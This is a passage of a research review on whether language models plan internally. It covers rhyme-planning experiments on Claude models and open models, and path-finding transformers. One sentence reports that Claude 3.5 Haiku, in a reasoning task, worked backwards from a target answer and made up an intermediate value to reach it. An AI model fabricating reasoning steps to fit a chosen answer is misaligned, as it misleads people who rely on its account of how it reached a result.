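The researchers traced the word "rabbit" back through the graph and found that an important part of the computation took place on the newline token between the two lines. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for words with similar endings, and these activated features for two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit". The candidate features then fed into features at the end of the second line that raise the probability of "rabbit". Other features responded to the "ab" sound that both candidates share with "grab". If Haiku had improvised, the sound of "grab it" and the idea of a hungry animal should have come together at the end of the second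 line instead.

The newline may just be a convenient place to store information. In other graphs, Lindsey and colleagues found important information stored on newlines, full stops and other punctuation. They did not study how Haiku learned to store the rhyme there. Training may have favored this because it helps with the later rhyme, which would be pre-caching, but representing a likely ending could also help a little in predicting "His".

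### Changing the planned word

To test the graph, the researchers suppressed or added features on the newline and let Haiku write the line. When they suppressed the features for "rabbit", Haiku wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead.

They then intervened at different positions, one token at a time, suppressing both candidates and adding a feature for "green" taken from another poem. Steering affected the last word only at the newline. The suppression result is weak evidence, because the candidate features were active only on the newline and there was nothing to suppress elsewhere. The failure of "green" at other positions is more informative, since a feature can be added where it isn't already active. The published test covers only one poem.

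The planned word also affected the words before it. In a separate graph for "like", the "rabbit" features on the newline activated comparison features that normally activate just before phrases such as "like a". Suppressing "rabbit" replaced this transition with one that suited "habit". When the researchers sampled the whole line 500 times for each intervention, its structure changed to fit the new ending.

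In a broader test, Lindsey and colleagues took a random sample of 25 poems and added the feature for "rabbit" or "green". Haiku ended its line on the added word in 70% of cases. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light" and originally ended in "night". With "green" added, the second line became "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it described the path of "a lone white rabbit". In both, the earlier words lead up to the ending. They do so much less in a poem about a bot named Claude, "who tried to be helpful and green". Another line that they list as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal as much as the word.

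In the moon poem, neither new ending rhymes with "light", so the added feature overrode the rhyme requirement that normally determines the candidate words. The Sokoban network, by contrast, rarely made a push that would trap a box, even when experimenters steered it towards one. Haiku may lack a comparable check on its planned rhymes, or the steering may have been strong enough to override one.

The 70% figure measures how often Haiku follows an imposed plan, not how often it makes its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They suggest that the transcoder may have no feature for some planned words, or that Haiku does not always plan.

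### The four tests applied to the couplet

The couplet meets the decoding test because features for possible last words are active before the line begins. The word "carrot" could activate "rabbit" even without the rhyme, but it has no such connection with "habit", so finding both candidates is better evidence of a search for rhymes than finding "rabbit" alone would be. The couplet also meets the test of use, since suppressing or adding a candidate changes the last word in the expected way.

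Haiku's choice of rhyme also meets the test of preparation, although the evidence comes from one closely studied poem and a few selected lines. The representation of the planned word "rabbit" affects the earlier word "like", much as an attention head in the chess network carries information from the third move back to the first. But the 70% figure counts only last words, so it doesn't show how often Haiku prepares for them. Hanna and Ameisen tested for preparation in smaller open models by checking whether the words written under steering made the new rhyme easier to predict. Those words did not, even in models of 8 to 14 billion parameters whose rhymes changed. Lindsey and colleagues report no such measurement for Haiku.

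In one other reported case, Haiku worked backwards from a target answer in a reasoning task, making up an intermediate value that would lead to that answer. This suggests that the model also prepares in tasks other than writing verse.

The two candidate words are weaker evidence that the model compares plans. Lindsey and colleagues describe Haiku as considering alternatives and holding several plans in parallel. Suppressing "rabbit" does make the model choose "habit", so the candidates' relative strength matters, as it did for competing routes in the Sokoban network. But the Sokoban network represented the steps of each route to the target, and that representation weakened when a wall blocked one of the steps. The features for "rabbit" and "habit" represent only possible last words. Nothing in the published graph represents the line that would lead to "habit", or how good that line would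 be.

Cruz's chess experiment suggests a stronger test. In it, damaging the later part of one line of play often raised the odds of the first move in the other. A similar test for a couplet would leave the features for "rabbit" and "habit" alone but make "rabbit" harder to reach, perhaps by requiring the second line to begin with words that don't lead naturally to it. If the "habit" feature then grew stronger at the newline, before Haiku had written any of the second line, the choice of rhyme would seem to depend on what each ending requires. Without such a result, the two features look more like a list of candidate rhymes than evidence of a search.

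### A stress test on small open models

Outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment on Haiku, because Anthropic has released neither the model's weights nor the transcoder. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried the position sweep on four open models: Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B (the largest, at 2.6 billion parameters). He used six public transcoders and ran everything on one consumer graphics card.

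Jacopin identified features differently from Lindsey and colleagues, who started from a finished line and traced which features had contributed to it. He could not compute attribution graphs for his transcoders on his hardware, so he compared the direction that each feature writes into the residual stream with the directions for words in the vocabulary. He then used a pronouncing dictionary to group the matching features by rhyme. This method finds features that make a model more likely to output a word, but it could miss a feature that represents the same word as a goal for later.

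In the first experiment, each prompt was a four-line poem that lacked only its last word. In seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, Jacopin suppressed features for the natural rhyme and added one for a different rhyme, at every position and at eight strengths. Steering had an effect at the last token in six combinations and one token earlier in the seventh. It raised the probability of the new rhyme word to 0.48 in Gemma and 0.85 in Llama, but to less than 0.01 in the other five combinations. Steering at a newline never had a detectable effect on the rhyme.

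This result doesn't show where the models choose their rhymes. A direction that favours a word will naturally have the most influence at the position that predicts the next token. Random directions also had the most influence there, though their effects were far smaller. The model also had only one word left to write, so it had no line to plan.

Jacopin therefore ended the prompt at the newline after the third line, steered the models at that newline and had them write the whole fourth line. Jacopin tested four combinations of model and transcoder, including Gemma with a more detailed transcoder. The table gives the number of lines without steering, then with steering.

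| Model and transcoder size | Lines per condition | Added word opens the line | Line ends in the added word's rhyme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 426,000 features | 720 | 0, then 703 | 21, then 38 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 2.5 million features | 720 | 0, then 366 | 0, then 0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 524,000 features | 540 | 1, then 470 | 0, then 4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 16,000 features per layer | 180 | 0, then 1 | 0, then 2 |

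In the first three rows, steering often changed the first word but hardly affected the last. A typical line from Gemma, "Around the beach he soon found out", opens with the added word, "around", but keeps the poem's original rhyme with "about".

The rise from 21 to 38 in the first row is partly an artefact, because a line that repeats "around" at its end counts as a success. When Jacopin excluded those lines, the counts were 17 and 23, a difference that chance could easily explain. His strictest count, which excludes every line containing "around", falls from 17 to 0, but this is weak evidence because only 17 of the 720 steered lines lack the word.

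These results could still reflect his choice of features. A feature that makes a model say "around" immediately is a poor test of whether the model can store "around" as an ending.

### Replacing the whole newline

Activation patching avoids this problem because it requires no features. Jacopin wrote pairs of poems that were identical until the last word of the third line, which set up a different rhyme in each. He ran Gemma 2 2B on one poem, copied the model's entire activation vector at the newline in every layer into its run on the other poem, and let it write the fourth line. If those vectors held a plan for the rhyme, copying them should have transferred it.

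The fourth line took the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without patching. The difference could be chance ($p = 0.12$). Gemma's frequent failures to rhyme do not explain the result, because without patching it still matched the poem's own rhyme in 357 lines, or 28%. If the newline alone determined the rhyme, patching should have redirected a similar number, and the experiment could have detected a shift of 1.4%.

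The vectors at the two newlines differed, so they contained some information about the word before. Patching also made the new line open with the other poem's rhyme word slightly more often, in 33 cases compared with 4. Gemma therefore used some of the information at the newline, but apparently not to choose the rhyme.

The patch did not change the last word of the third line, so a plan stored on that word would have remained intact. Maar and colleagues found that in the larger Gemma 2 9B, steering worked at both the last word and the newline. In that model, a feature for words that rhyme with "night" was active on the newline after the first line of a couplet but not after the second, when no further rhyme was needed.

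Jacopin considers three explanations: the models may be too small, they may have a plan that his features could not reveal, or they may improvise. The patching result counts against a hidden plan on Gemma's newline, but he could not run that test on the other models. He calls his findings a boundary condition rather than a refutation, because planning on the newline may appear only in larger models. He estimates that Haiku is a hundred to a thousand times the size of the models he tested.

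That reading seems fair, and other work on open models also suggests it. *Where's the Plan?*, for example, could detect the rhyme at the newline only in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models it tested. But Jacopin's models and Haiku also differed in training. Jacopin used base models, which had learned only to continue text, while Haiku had further training as an assistant. His models also needed three lines of verse as a lead-in to rhyme at all, so they are a poor guide to how a model that rhymes well does it.

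He also notes that the original report omits two important details, the steering strengths and the baseline probabilities. The best strength in his own experiments ranged from 1 to 25. In Qwen3-0.6B, the target word's probability rose 3.5-fold with one added feature and 33,860-fold with another. A sweep that uses one hand-picked feature at one strength could therefore misrepresent where a model is sensitive.

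### Planned rhymes in newer Claude models

Anthropic's researchers have since found signs of planned rhymes in two larger models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tested the carrot couplet again, this time on Claude Opus 4.6. They trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. At the newline, the description included both "rabbit" and "habit".

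This evidence is weaker than it looks because the describer is a capable language model, and it could infer "rabbit" from an activation that conveys only a carrot and the sound of "grab it". To test the description, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted both versions back into activations and used the difference between them to steer the model at the newline. When the steering was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in roughly equal numbers.

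The steering succeeded only about half the time and sometimes produced garbled lines. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may lie mainly in another layer or be spread over several tokens, or that the rebuilt activation may be inaccurate. The edit also replaced the food, so the change could partly reflect a new topic that suits a mouse. In their main example, the line became "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Only one adjective changed apart from the ending, so there is little sign that the model prepared the line for its new ending.

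*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) gives an example from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which a word before the rhyme does change. For each word in the vocabulary, the researchers calculated a direction in the model's activations that, on average over 1,000 prompts, makes the model more likely to say that word now or later. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", the activations at the start of the next line pointed towards "fight", and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced the "fight" direction with the "light" direction, the ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light".

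The change from "coming" to "morning" matters more than the change of rhyme, because the directions were chosen to make the model say particular words. It is consistent with the model planning a rhyme and choosing earlier words to lead up to it. But "morning" often goes with "light", so the new direction may have made "morning" more likely by association. The researchers also swapped the directions at every position, so the example cannot show that the plan took effect at the newline.

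## What do language models do on game-like and path-finding tasks?

Leela and Claude 3.5 Haiku differ in both design and task, so comparing Leela's chess with Haiku's poetry cannot show which difference matters. Researchers can separate the two by giving transformers built like language models a task with definite steps and goals.

### Chess written as text

The closest comparison with Leela would be a language model that plays chess. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small models with 25 and 50 million parameters on 16 million human games. The models received each game as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learned only to predict the next character. The larger one made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the engine Stockfish set to a rating of about 1300.

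Linear probes identified what stood on each square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for probes on a model with random weights. Karvonen picked a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's vector for it, which erased the piece from the model's internal board but not from the transcript. This raised the share of the model's moves that were legal on a board without the piece from about 41% to 92%.

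This is strong evidence that the model tracks the board and uses that information. But the board follows from moves already in the transcript, while look-ahead requires a representation of moves that nobody has played yet. A player can know where every piece stands and still choose each move by a rule of thumb. *Mixture of Masters* (2026), a paper on chess language models, attributes look-ahead to Leela but only representations of board state and player skill to models trained on transcripts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly presents a model trained on Othello transcripts as evidence of board tracking, and leaves open how far language models plan with their spatial representations.

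Searches of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that looks for future moves inside a model trained on game transcripts, though one may exist. One difficulty is knowing where in the model to look, because Leela has an input position for every square, whereas a transcript model has one for every character, and none of these corresponds to h4 before a piece moves there.

The closest recent result comes from an image model. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a model that learned to draw its chosen move on a picture of the board. Probes on its activations predicted two future moves better than any baseline, including one that was given the board and the true first move. That comparison matters because the later moves could be easy to guess once the first is known. A comparable result for language models is still missing.

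### Climbing a tree from the goal

Researchers have studied path-finding more closely. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer, built like a language model, to find paths in trees. It had six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. Each prompt listed the edges of a 16-node tree in random order, then named a goal and the root. The model had to write the path from the root to the goal, one node per forward pass. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of new trees. Memorisation cannot explain this, because there are about $2 \times 10^{20}$ such trees.

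In a smaller tree with root A and the edges A→B, A→C, B→D, B→E, C→F, F→G and F→H, the correct path to G is A, C, F, G. The first choice, between B and C, is the hard one because it depends on what lies further down. Working upwards from G is easier because no node has more than one parent.

The model works upwards from the goal. In the first layer, attention copies each parent's name to the position of its child, so that the position for G in the edge F→G also records F. Attention also copies the goal to the last position in the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. In each later layer, the attention head finds the edge that ends in the node it has just reached and retrieves that edge's parent.

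| Layer | What attention brings to the last position |
|---|---|
| 1 | G, the goal |
| 2 | F, the parent of G |
| 3 | C, the parent of F |
| 4 | A, the parent of C |

The climb has now reached A, the start of the path, so the model writes C next. On the next pass, it starts again from G, climbs until it reaches C, and writes F.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account by swapping the outputs of attention heads between trees. If the head in layer 3 writes only the node two edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between trees that have the same node in that position. These swaps barely changed performance on paths of up to five edges.

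The limit is five edges because a network with $L$ layers can climb at most $L-1$. The model handles longer paths by using spare positions in the prompt, such as commas, as working memory. Suppose the tree continued from G through I and J to a new goal, K, six edges from A. The last position can climb from K to G in layers 2 to 4. Meanwhile, a spare position may have started at G and climbed to A. A later layer can then join the two pieces where they overlap.

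A probe could read these stored pieces with an F1 of 0.93. When the researchers replaced the contents of the spare positions with those from another tree, predictions did not change for goals up to four edges away and hardly changed at five. For goals farther away, the replacement made predictions considerably worse.

The model computes the stored pieces before it reaches the goal, because the goal comes after the edges and attention cannot access later tokens. This looks like pre-caching, since a path up the tree is of little use for predicting the next edge in a shuffled list. Many of the stored pieces will be useless for the goal that follows.

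If the goal is too far away even for this, the model falls back on a rule of thumb and favours child nodes that have children of their own. In the extended tree, the model would correctly choose G over H at node F, but the rule would not help it choose between B and C at the root.

Brinkmann and colleagues do not claim that large language models use this algorithm. They trained their model only on this task, and its vocabulary had separate tokens for a node as a parent and as a child, which makes edges easier to follow. They also limited their analysis to prompts that listed the edges from the leaves upwards.

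### Searching from every node at once

In a general graph, a node can have several parents, so working backwards also involves choices. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) used directed graphs without cycles and asked the model for only the next node on a path from the start to the goal. They measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps a solver must explore before it can tell the right branch from the wrong ones.

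The choice of training graphs had a large effect. Random graphs rarely need a lookahead of more than one or two, and a six-layer network trained on them did badly even at a lookahead of five. A second network of the same size was nearly perfect on every kind of test graph after training on graphs with lookaheads spread evenly from 1 to 20. These graphs were built so that shortcuts such as counting a node's edges would not help. A network trained only on lookaheads up to 12 could also handle 13 and 14, but not longer ones.

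To find out how the networks did this, Saparov and colleagues set each attention entry to zero or to a large value and noted which changes affected the answer. They then altered the input to see which nodes each important entry depended on, and traced the chain of important entries from the answer back to the prompt.

The chains pointed to an algorithm in which every node's position stores the set of nodes it can reach. In each layer, a position finds a node at the edge of its set and adds that node's set to its own:

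$$R_{l+1}(v) = R_l(v) \cup R_l(u), \qquad u \in R_l(v)$$

Here $R_l(v)$ is the set stored for node $v$ after layer $l$. If C can reach G in two steps and G can reach J in two, a single merge adds J, which is four steps from C, to C's set. The distance a set covers can therefore double with each layer, from one step to two, four and eight, while the tree-climbing network gains one edge per layer. The trained networks did not always make the largest merge available, probably because they had more layers than their graphs required. The method found this algorithm in nearly all the examples examined from the trained networks, but not in an untrained network.

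Unlike in a language model, every position in these networks could attend to every other, including later ones. Saparov and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their experiments on graph size and model size with ordinary language-model attention, which excludes later positions. However, they extracted the algorithm only from networks without that restriction.

Learning became much harder as the graphs grew. For each graph size, the researchers trained 14 eight-layer networks from different random starting weights on 236 million examples. The share that learned the task fell almost to zero on the largest graphs. They also trained networks of widely different sizes on graphs of up to 31 nodes. The larger networks reached a mediocre solution sooner but showed no clear advantage in finding the correct one.

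Three layers were enough for a network to learn to continue a written depth-first search, in which the solver follows one branch and backs up at a dead end. But even with the steps written out, learning became harder on larger graphs. Larger networks needed fewer examples but more computation per example, so total computation did not fall.

Saparov and colleagues conclude that scale alone is unlikely to produce robust search. This is reasonable for small networks trained from scratch, but they acknowledge that much larger models might behave differently.

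### Traces of the route not taken

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) looked for planning by measuring how much one part of a model's computation reveals about another. They trained models with the GPT-3 Small architecture on an artificial grammar and on path-finding, then trained a second network to compress each block of hidden states into one vector and replace that vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list. The entry's number is the block's code. A decoder has to rebuild the hidden states from the entry, so the codes must preserve the main differences between blocks.

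The researchers then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together and calculated their mutual information:

$$I(Z_A;Z_B)=H(Z_B)-H(Z_B\mid Z_A)$$

Here $H(Z_B)$ is the uncertainty about the code $Z_B$, and $H(Z_B\mid Z_A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the code $Z_A$ is known. $Z_A$ summarised the model's computation on the prompt, and $Z_B$ summarised the final-layer state from which the model later chose a particular token. Each score is a result divided by the largest result in the same experiment, so the scores show how information changes with distance but are not an absolute measure of planning.

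On the grammar, the score fell to about a fifth of its initial value after ten tokens, but on path-finding it stayed high along the whole route. For paths with two intermediate nodes, the model's computation on the prompt contained more information about the second node than the first, as we would expect if the model worked backward from the goal.

Part of this contrast may come from the tasks. In path-finding, a list of edges with a fixed start and goal restricts every node on the path, whereas the beginning of a sentence leaves its later words fairly open. Any good summary of the prompt would therefore contain more information about later tokens in path-finding than in ordinary text. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, so they cannot show that the model used this information.

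They also tested whether the model represents routes it does not take. Each graph had two correct paths and a decoy that shared no nodes with them. For problems the model solved, they divided the prompt summary's mutual information with the unchosen correct path by its mutual information with the decoy. A ratio above 1 means the summary contains more information about the unchosen correct path than about the decoy.

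| Path length and training | Ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Four nodes, next-token | 7.60 | 92% |
| Four nodes, multi-token | 6.29 | 88% |
| Six nodes, next-token | 1.45 | 60% |
| Six nodes, multi-token | 1.82 | 85% |

The decoy is a useful control, but it never reaches the goal, so a summary that recorded only the goal's neighbours could also produce a ratio above 1. The model might also give some probability to both correct first steps without working out where either leads.

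Multi-token training, which requires the model to predict several future tokens at once, helped considerably on long paths but not on short ones. It barely extended the horizon on the grammar. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found no consistent difference between the two kinds of training.

### Path-finding in large pretrained models

All of these path-finding networks were trained on artificial data from the start. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) also tested large models that had already been trained on text. They used star graphs, in which several branches of equal length extend from a central node and the goal is at the end of one branch. The model had to name the first node on the correct branch immediately, without writing out any reasoning. Nothing near the centre distinguishes the branches, so the model can beat guessing only by connecting the goal to the centre internally.

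A transformer with 1.6 million parameters, trained from scratch, managed three steps. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five after further training on the task (fine-tuning). GPT-5.4, with its hidden reasoning turned off and examples in the prompt, reached seven. These figures are generous because a model passed a given depth if its accuracy was detectably above chance for at least one of the branch counts tested.

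On graphs deeper than those in training, the fine-tuned models' wrong answers were usually on the correct branch but too far from the centre, which suggests that the models worked back from the goal and stopped too early. In the small transformer, attention also concentrated on the edges between the goal and the centre, but the evidence for the large models is only behavioural.

When the researchers trained models to write out the steps back from the goal, the models could solve 20-step graphs after 20 updates. They did far better than Saparov and colleagues' small networks, but star graphs are simpler and these models had learned to handle text before training on the task.

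### Stacking blocks

In *Unlocking the Future*, Men, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied the internals of two pretrained seven-billion-parameter models, Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7B. They used Blocksworld, a planning puzzle in which the solver moves coloured blocks one at a time to turn one set of stacks into another. After fine-tuning on 567 problems, the models completed 61% and 63% of the hardest plans, which had six blocks and six steps. Picking up a block and putting it down are separate steps, so a six-step plan has three moves.

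The researchers chose 400 solved problems and trained probes to predict the colour at each future step. At the first step, a probe on Llama predicted the colour at the sixth step with 51% accuracy, compared with about 17% for random guessing among six colours. Accuracy improved as the sixth step approached.

This is weak evidence of planning because the prompt describes the finished stacks. If the grey block has to end up on the black one, some step will probably put it there, and a probe could predict that step from the goal description alone. Men and colleagues report no baseline that predicts the steps from the text or from an untrained model. Xu and colleagues also point out that simple rules of thumb can do fairly well on Blocksworld.

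Men and colleagues offer a second experiment as causal evidence. They prevented the model from attending to the colours in all earlier steps, then made one step visible again. Restoring the second step raised the probability of the correct sixth step by 0.24. They argue that a greedy model, one that considers only the next action, would gain nothing from earlier decisions. But even a greedy model needs the blocks' current positions, and earlier steps contain that information. The experiment shows that the model uses the record of its past moves, which is closer to Karvonen's board tracking than to look-ahead.

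### Which results show search

| Work | Look-ahead | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Karvonen | Not tested | Not tested |
| Brinkmann and colleagues | Shown by intervention | Unnecessary on short paths; limited on longer ones |
| Saparov and colleagues | Shown by intervention | Likely, but dead ends not tested |
| Ustaomeroglu and colleagues | Suggested by correlations | Suggested by correlations |
| Xu and colleagues | Required by the task | Not established |
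| Men and colleagues | Weak evidence from probes | Not tested |

The tree-climbing network is the clearest case of look-ahead without search. It represents nodes several steps away and uses them to choose the next one, but within its depth limit it follows a single path with no choices to make. When the path is longer than that limit, the network also builds pieces of other paths and uses a piece if it connects with the path from the goal. This is a simple form of selection, but there is no evidence that the network ranks complete paths.

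The algorithm that Saparov and colleagues describe would count as search under this report's definition. If each neighbour of the start stores the set of nodes it can reach, the network can compare those sets and move to the neighbour whose set contains the goal. However, they counted an example as explained when they could trace the merges along the correct path, and did not require the same for dead ends. A more direct test would edit a dead-end neighbour's set to include the goal, then check whether the network moved to that neighbour instead.

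## Does internal planning grow with model size?

The evidence on model size is mixed so far. Wu and colleagues' Pythia results suggest that larger language models pre-cache more, and Jacopin found no clear sign of planned rhymes in models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. But larger transformers were not clearly better at learning graph search. Three 2026 studies that ran the same tests on language models of many sizes all found that signs of planning increase with size. They disagree about small models. One reported planning in models with a billion parameters, while another found that only models with 14 billion or more reliably passed a simple test.

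### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters choose the right article before a noun such as "accountant". They used 458 descriptions of jobs and objects. A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so the researchers scored the two articles separately.

Every model wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, never wrote "an". Accuracy on "an" rose through the 4 and 8 billion parameter models and was above 80% at 14 billion.

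In a second task, models completed sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the answer, 1, requires "is". The 8B and larger models always chose the right verb, while smaller ones mostly wrote "are". The smaller models could do the arithmetic. When the researchers supplied the verb, even the smallest models gave the correct number, and they usually did so after the wrong verb too, as in "there are 1 dog". The smaller models may have worked out the number only after the verb, or worked it out earlier but not used it to choose the verb.

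Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders and attribution graphs, much as Lindsey and colleagues had done with Haiku. In the 14B model, features for accounting were active at the word "is", before the article, and activated other features that favour "an". When the researchers set features of this kind to zero in sentences that a model had completed correctly, the probability of "an" fell. When they multiplied the same features by five in sentences that a model had got wrong, the probability of "an" rose considerably. Amplifying random features instead did not help. Neither change to the original features had much effect on sentences that needed "a", which makes sense if the models write "a" by default and need to know the noun only to override that default.

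Amplification also worked in the 4B and 8B models. When these models failed, they had far fewer of the noun's features active than when they succeeded. They seem to have the link from noun to article, but often don't activate the noun enough to use it. The two smallest models rarely had any of these features active.

The effect depends on intermediate features that connect the noun with its article. When the researchers amplified the noun's features again while holding all other features fixed, most of the benefit disappeared. If the vector for "accountant" just happened to resemble the one for "an", amplifying it would make both words more likely directly, and the benefit would have remained. The models might also treat "an accountant" as a single unit, but this is less plausible for "is 1 dog".

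Even the 14B model plans only in some settings. No model chose the Spanish article "la" in more than 60% of the cases that needed it, and few features for the Spanish nouns were active. Results were better for Chinese measure words, which work like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". Swapping noun features among ten sentences changed the measure word as intended in about 20% to 52% of cases, generally more often in larger models. But when the researchers added noun features from the "an" task to the openings of children's stories, the models often wrote the noun and seldom put "a" or "an" before it, so whether noun features prepare the article apparently depends on context.

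### Rhymes in the Qwen-3 models

An article comes just before its noun, so the first task requires very little planning ahead. To test planning over a longer span, Hanna and Ameisen gave the models the first lines of 985 couplets and had them write the second lines. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% counting words that share only a vowel sound.

The attribution graphs mostly resembled improvisation, with little sign of a plan when the model began the second line. Near the end of that line, features that recognise an approaching line ending activated and directed attention back to the end of the first line. This activated features for the rhyme sound, which made a rhyming word more likely. When the researchers amplified the line-ending features early in the line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens sooner.

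Hanna and Ameisen then tested forward and backward planning separately. For forward planning, they suppressed the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and amplified those for a different sound. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is fairly high for models that normally rhyme in 50% to 60% of couplets.

To test for backward planning, the researchers had to check whether the words before the rhyme had changed to suit it. For example, a model might first write "The fox crept back into its den", then write "The fox looked up and saw the light" when steered towards words that rhyme with "night". The researchers remove the last word of each line and have the steered model complete both. If the model chose the earlier words in the second line to lead to its ending, it should produce the new rhyme more often after "The fox looked up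 and saw the" than after "The fox crept back into its".

The Qwen-3 models reached the new rhyme about equally often from either beginning, even though steering changed the earlier words. In the 8B and 14B models, it changed them more than random sampling did. The test could miss a modest amount of preparation because the steering stays on while the model completes the lines, and a strong push towards the new sound could produce a rhyme after any beginning.

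Hanna and Ameisen did find hints of planning over a few words. In some of the 14B model's couplets, a feature for a specific word such as "night" became active before the phrase "in the night". They used such features to steer models that were continuing fragments of children's stories. The models sometimes wrote text that led up to the new word, such as "had a recurring dream" when steered towards "dream", and larger models did so more often. Even at 14B, only 10% of the outputs contained the word, led up to it and made sense.

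### Signs of planning at one billion parameters

Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. They concluded that implicit planning is universal and already present in models with 1 billion parameters, the smallest they tested.

They steered without transcoders. For each of ten rhyme sounds, they collected 85 first lines of couplets and averaged the model's activations at the end of the line. The vector that changes sound $A$ to sound $B$ is

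$$s_{A\to B} = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_B - \bar{x}_A)$$

where $\bar{x}_A$ and $\bar{x}_B$ are the two averages. They added this vector at one token, in the layer where it had the largest effect, and generated 1,000 second lines for each change of sound.

Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model. In most of them, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the model rhymes without steering. The words before the rhyme changed too. Without steering, Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards the sound of "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

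To measure preparation, Maar and colleagues used the completion test from the first section, in which the model supplies a new last word without seeing the first line. They switched off steering for this step. In every model, the new word had the original rhyme sound more often than chance, which they estimated from how often other rhyme sounds appeared. The models completed steered lines with the new rhyme sound at nearly the same rate as they completed ordinary lines with the original one.

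The result for ordinary lines may partly reflect topic rather than rhyme. A first line that ends in "night" is often about night-time, and a second line on the same topic could lead to "light" even if the model did not plan the rhyme. The result for steered lines is better evidence, because the first line keeps its topic while the target sound changes. The steering vector could still carry some of the meaning of the words used to compute it, though averaging over 85 lines should reduce this.

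Larger models generally scored higher on these measures. Instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests, also scored higher than base models of the same size. But size had much less effect on where in the line steering first changed a model's predictions.

Maar and colleagues used the same method on questions whose answers need different articles, such as "an eye" and "a heart". In all 23 models, steering from one answer to the other made the new noun and its matching article more common. This is weaker evidence of planning than it seems, because the steering vector comes from comparing questions that lead to "an" with questions that lead to "a", so it may change the article directly, without going through the noun. Hanna and Ameisen ruled out such a shortcut by holding other features fixed, but Maar and colleagues did not run an equivalent test on these questions.

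A smaller experiment on Gemma 3 27B partly fills this gap. One prompt described losing 4 of 7 keys and asked how many were left, and the model normally continued "Now there" with "are 3". Steering towards an answer of 1 made it write "is" in 93% of attempts and "1" in 58%. When the researchers inserted "is" without steering, the model never wrote "1", so the steering must have changed the number as well as the verb. However, steering rarely changed the number in the rest of the test set.

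### Where the models keep the rhyme

Intervening at the last word of the first line is an awkward way to test for planning, because even a model that improvises needs that word's sound to rhyme with it. The intervention may change only the information the model retrieves when it chooses the rhyme. A newline has no sound of its own, so if the rhyme depends on the newline, the model has at least moved information about the sound there before starting the second line.

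*Where's the Plan?* compares the two positions in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. It first trains probes to predict the last word of the second line, and measures how much better a probe does at the newline than at the token after it. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, the newline had no detectable advantage in models of up to 8B, but a clear one in the largest models (32B and 70B). In Gemma 3, it had an advantage at every size, rising from 11 percentage points at 1B to 38 at 27B.

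The researchers next tested whether the models use this information. They copied activations from a poem whose first line ended in a different word, such as "fear" instead of "fright", and counted how often the second line took the other poem's rhyme. The table gives the rates for patching every layer at one position.

| Model | Patching the last word | Patching the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |
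| Qwen3-4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Each rate comes from 100 lines but only five pairs of prompts, so small differences mean little. The contrast at the newline, however, is far too large to dismiss. Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the rhyme information there, though probes could read the rhyme at the newline in other models too.

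Patching single layers of Gemma-3-27B showed that the last word influenced the rhyme in the early layers and lost most of that influence around layer 30 of 62. The newline became influential at the same point, and patching it had its largest effect, 63%, at layer 33. Five attention heads carry most of the information from the last word to the newline, and changing only what they carried redirected 57% of the rhymes.

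The experiment shows where Gemma-3-27B stores information about the rhyme, but not whether the model prepares for the rhyme. *Where's the Plan?* scored only the ending of the second line, and the prompts already contained that line's first few words. A model could store the sound at the newline and still choose the rhyming word only on reaching the end of the line.

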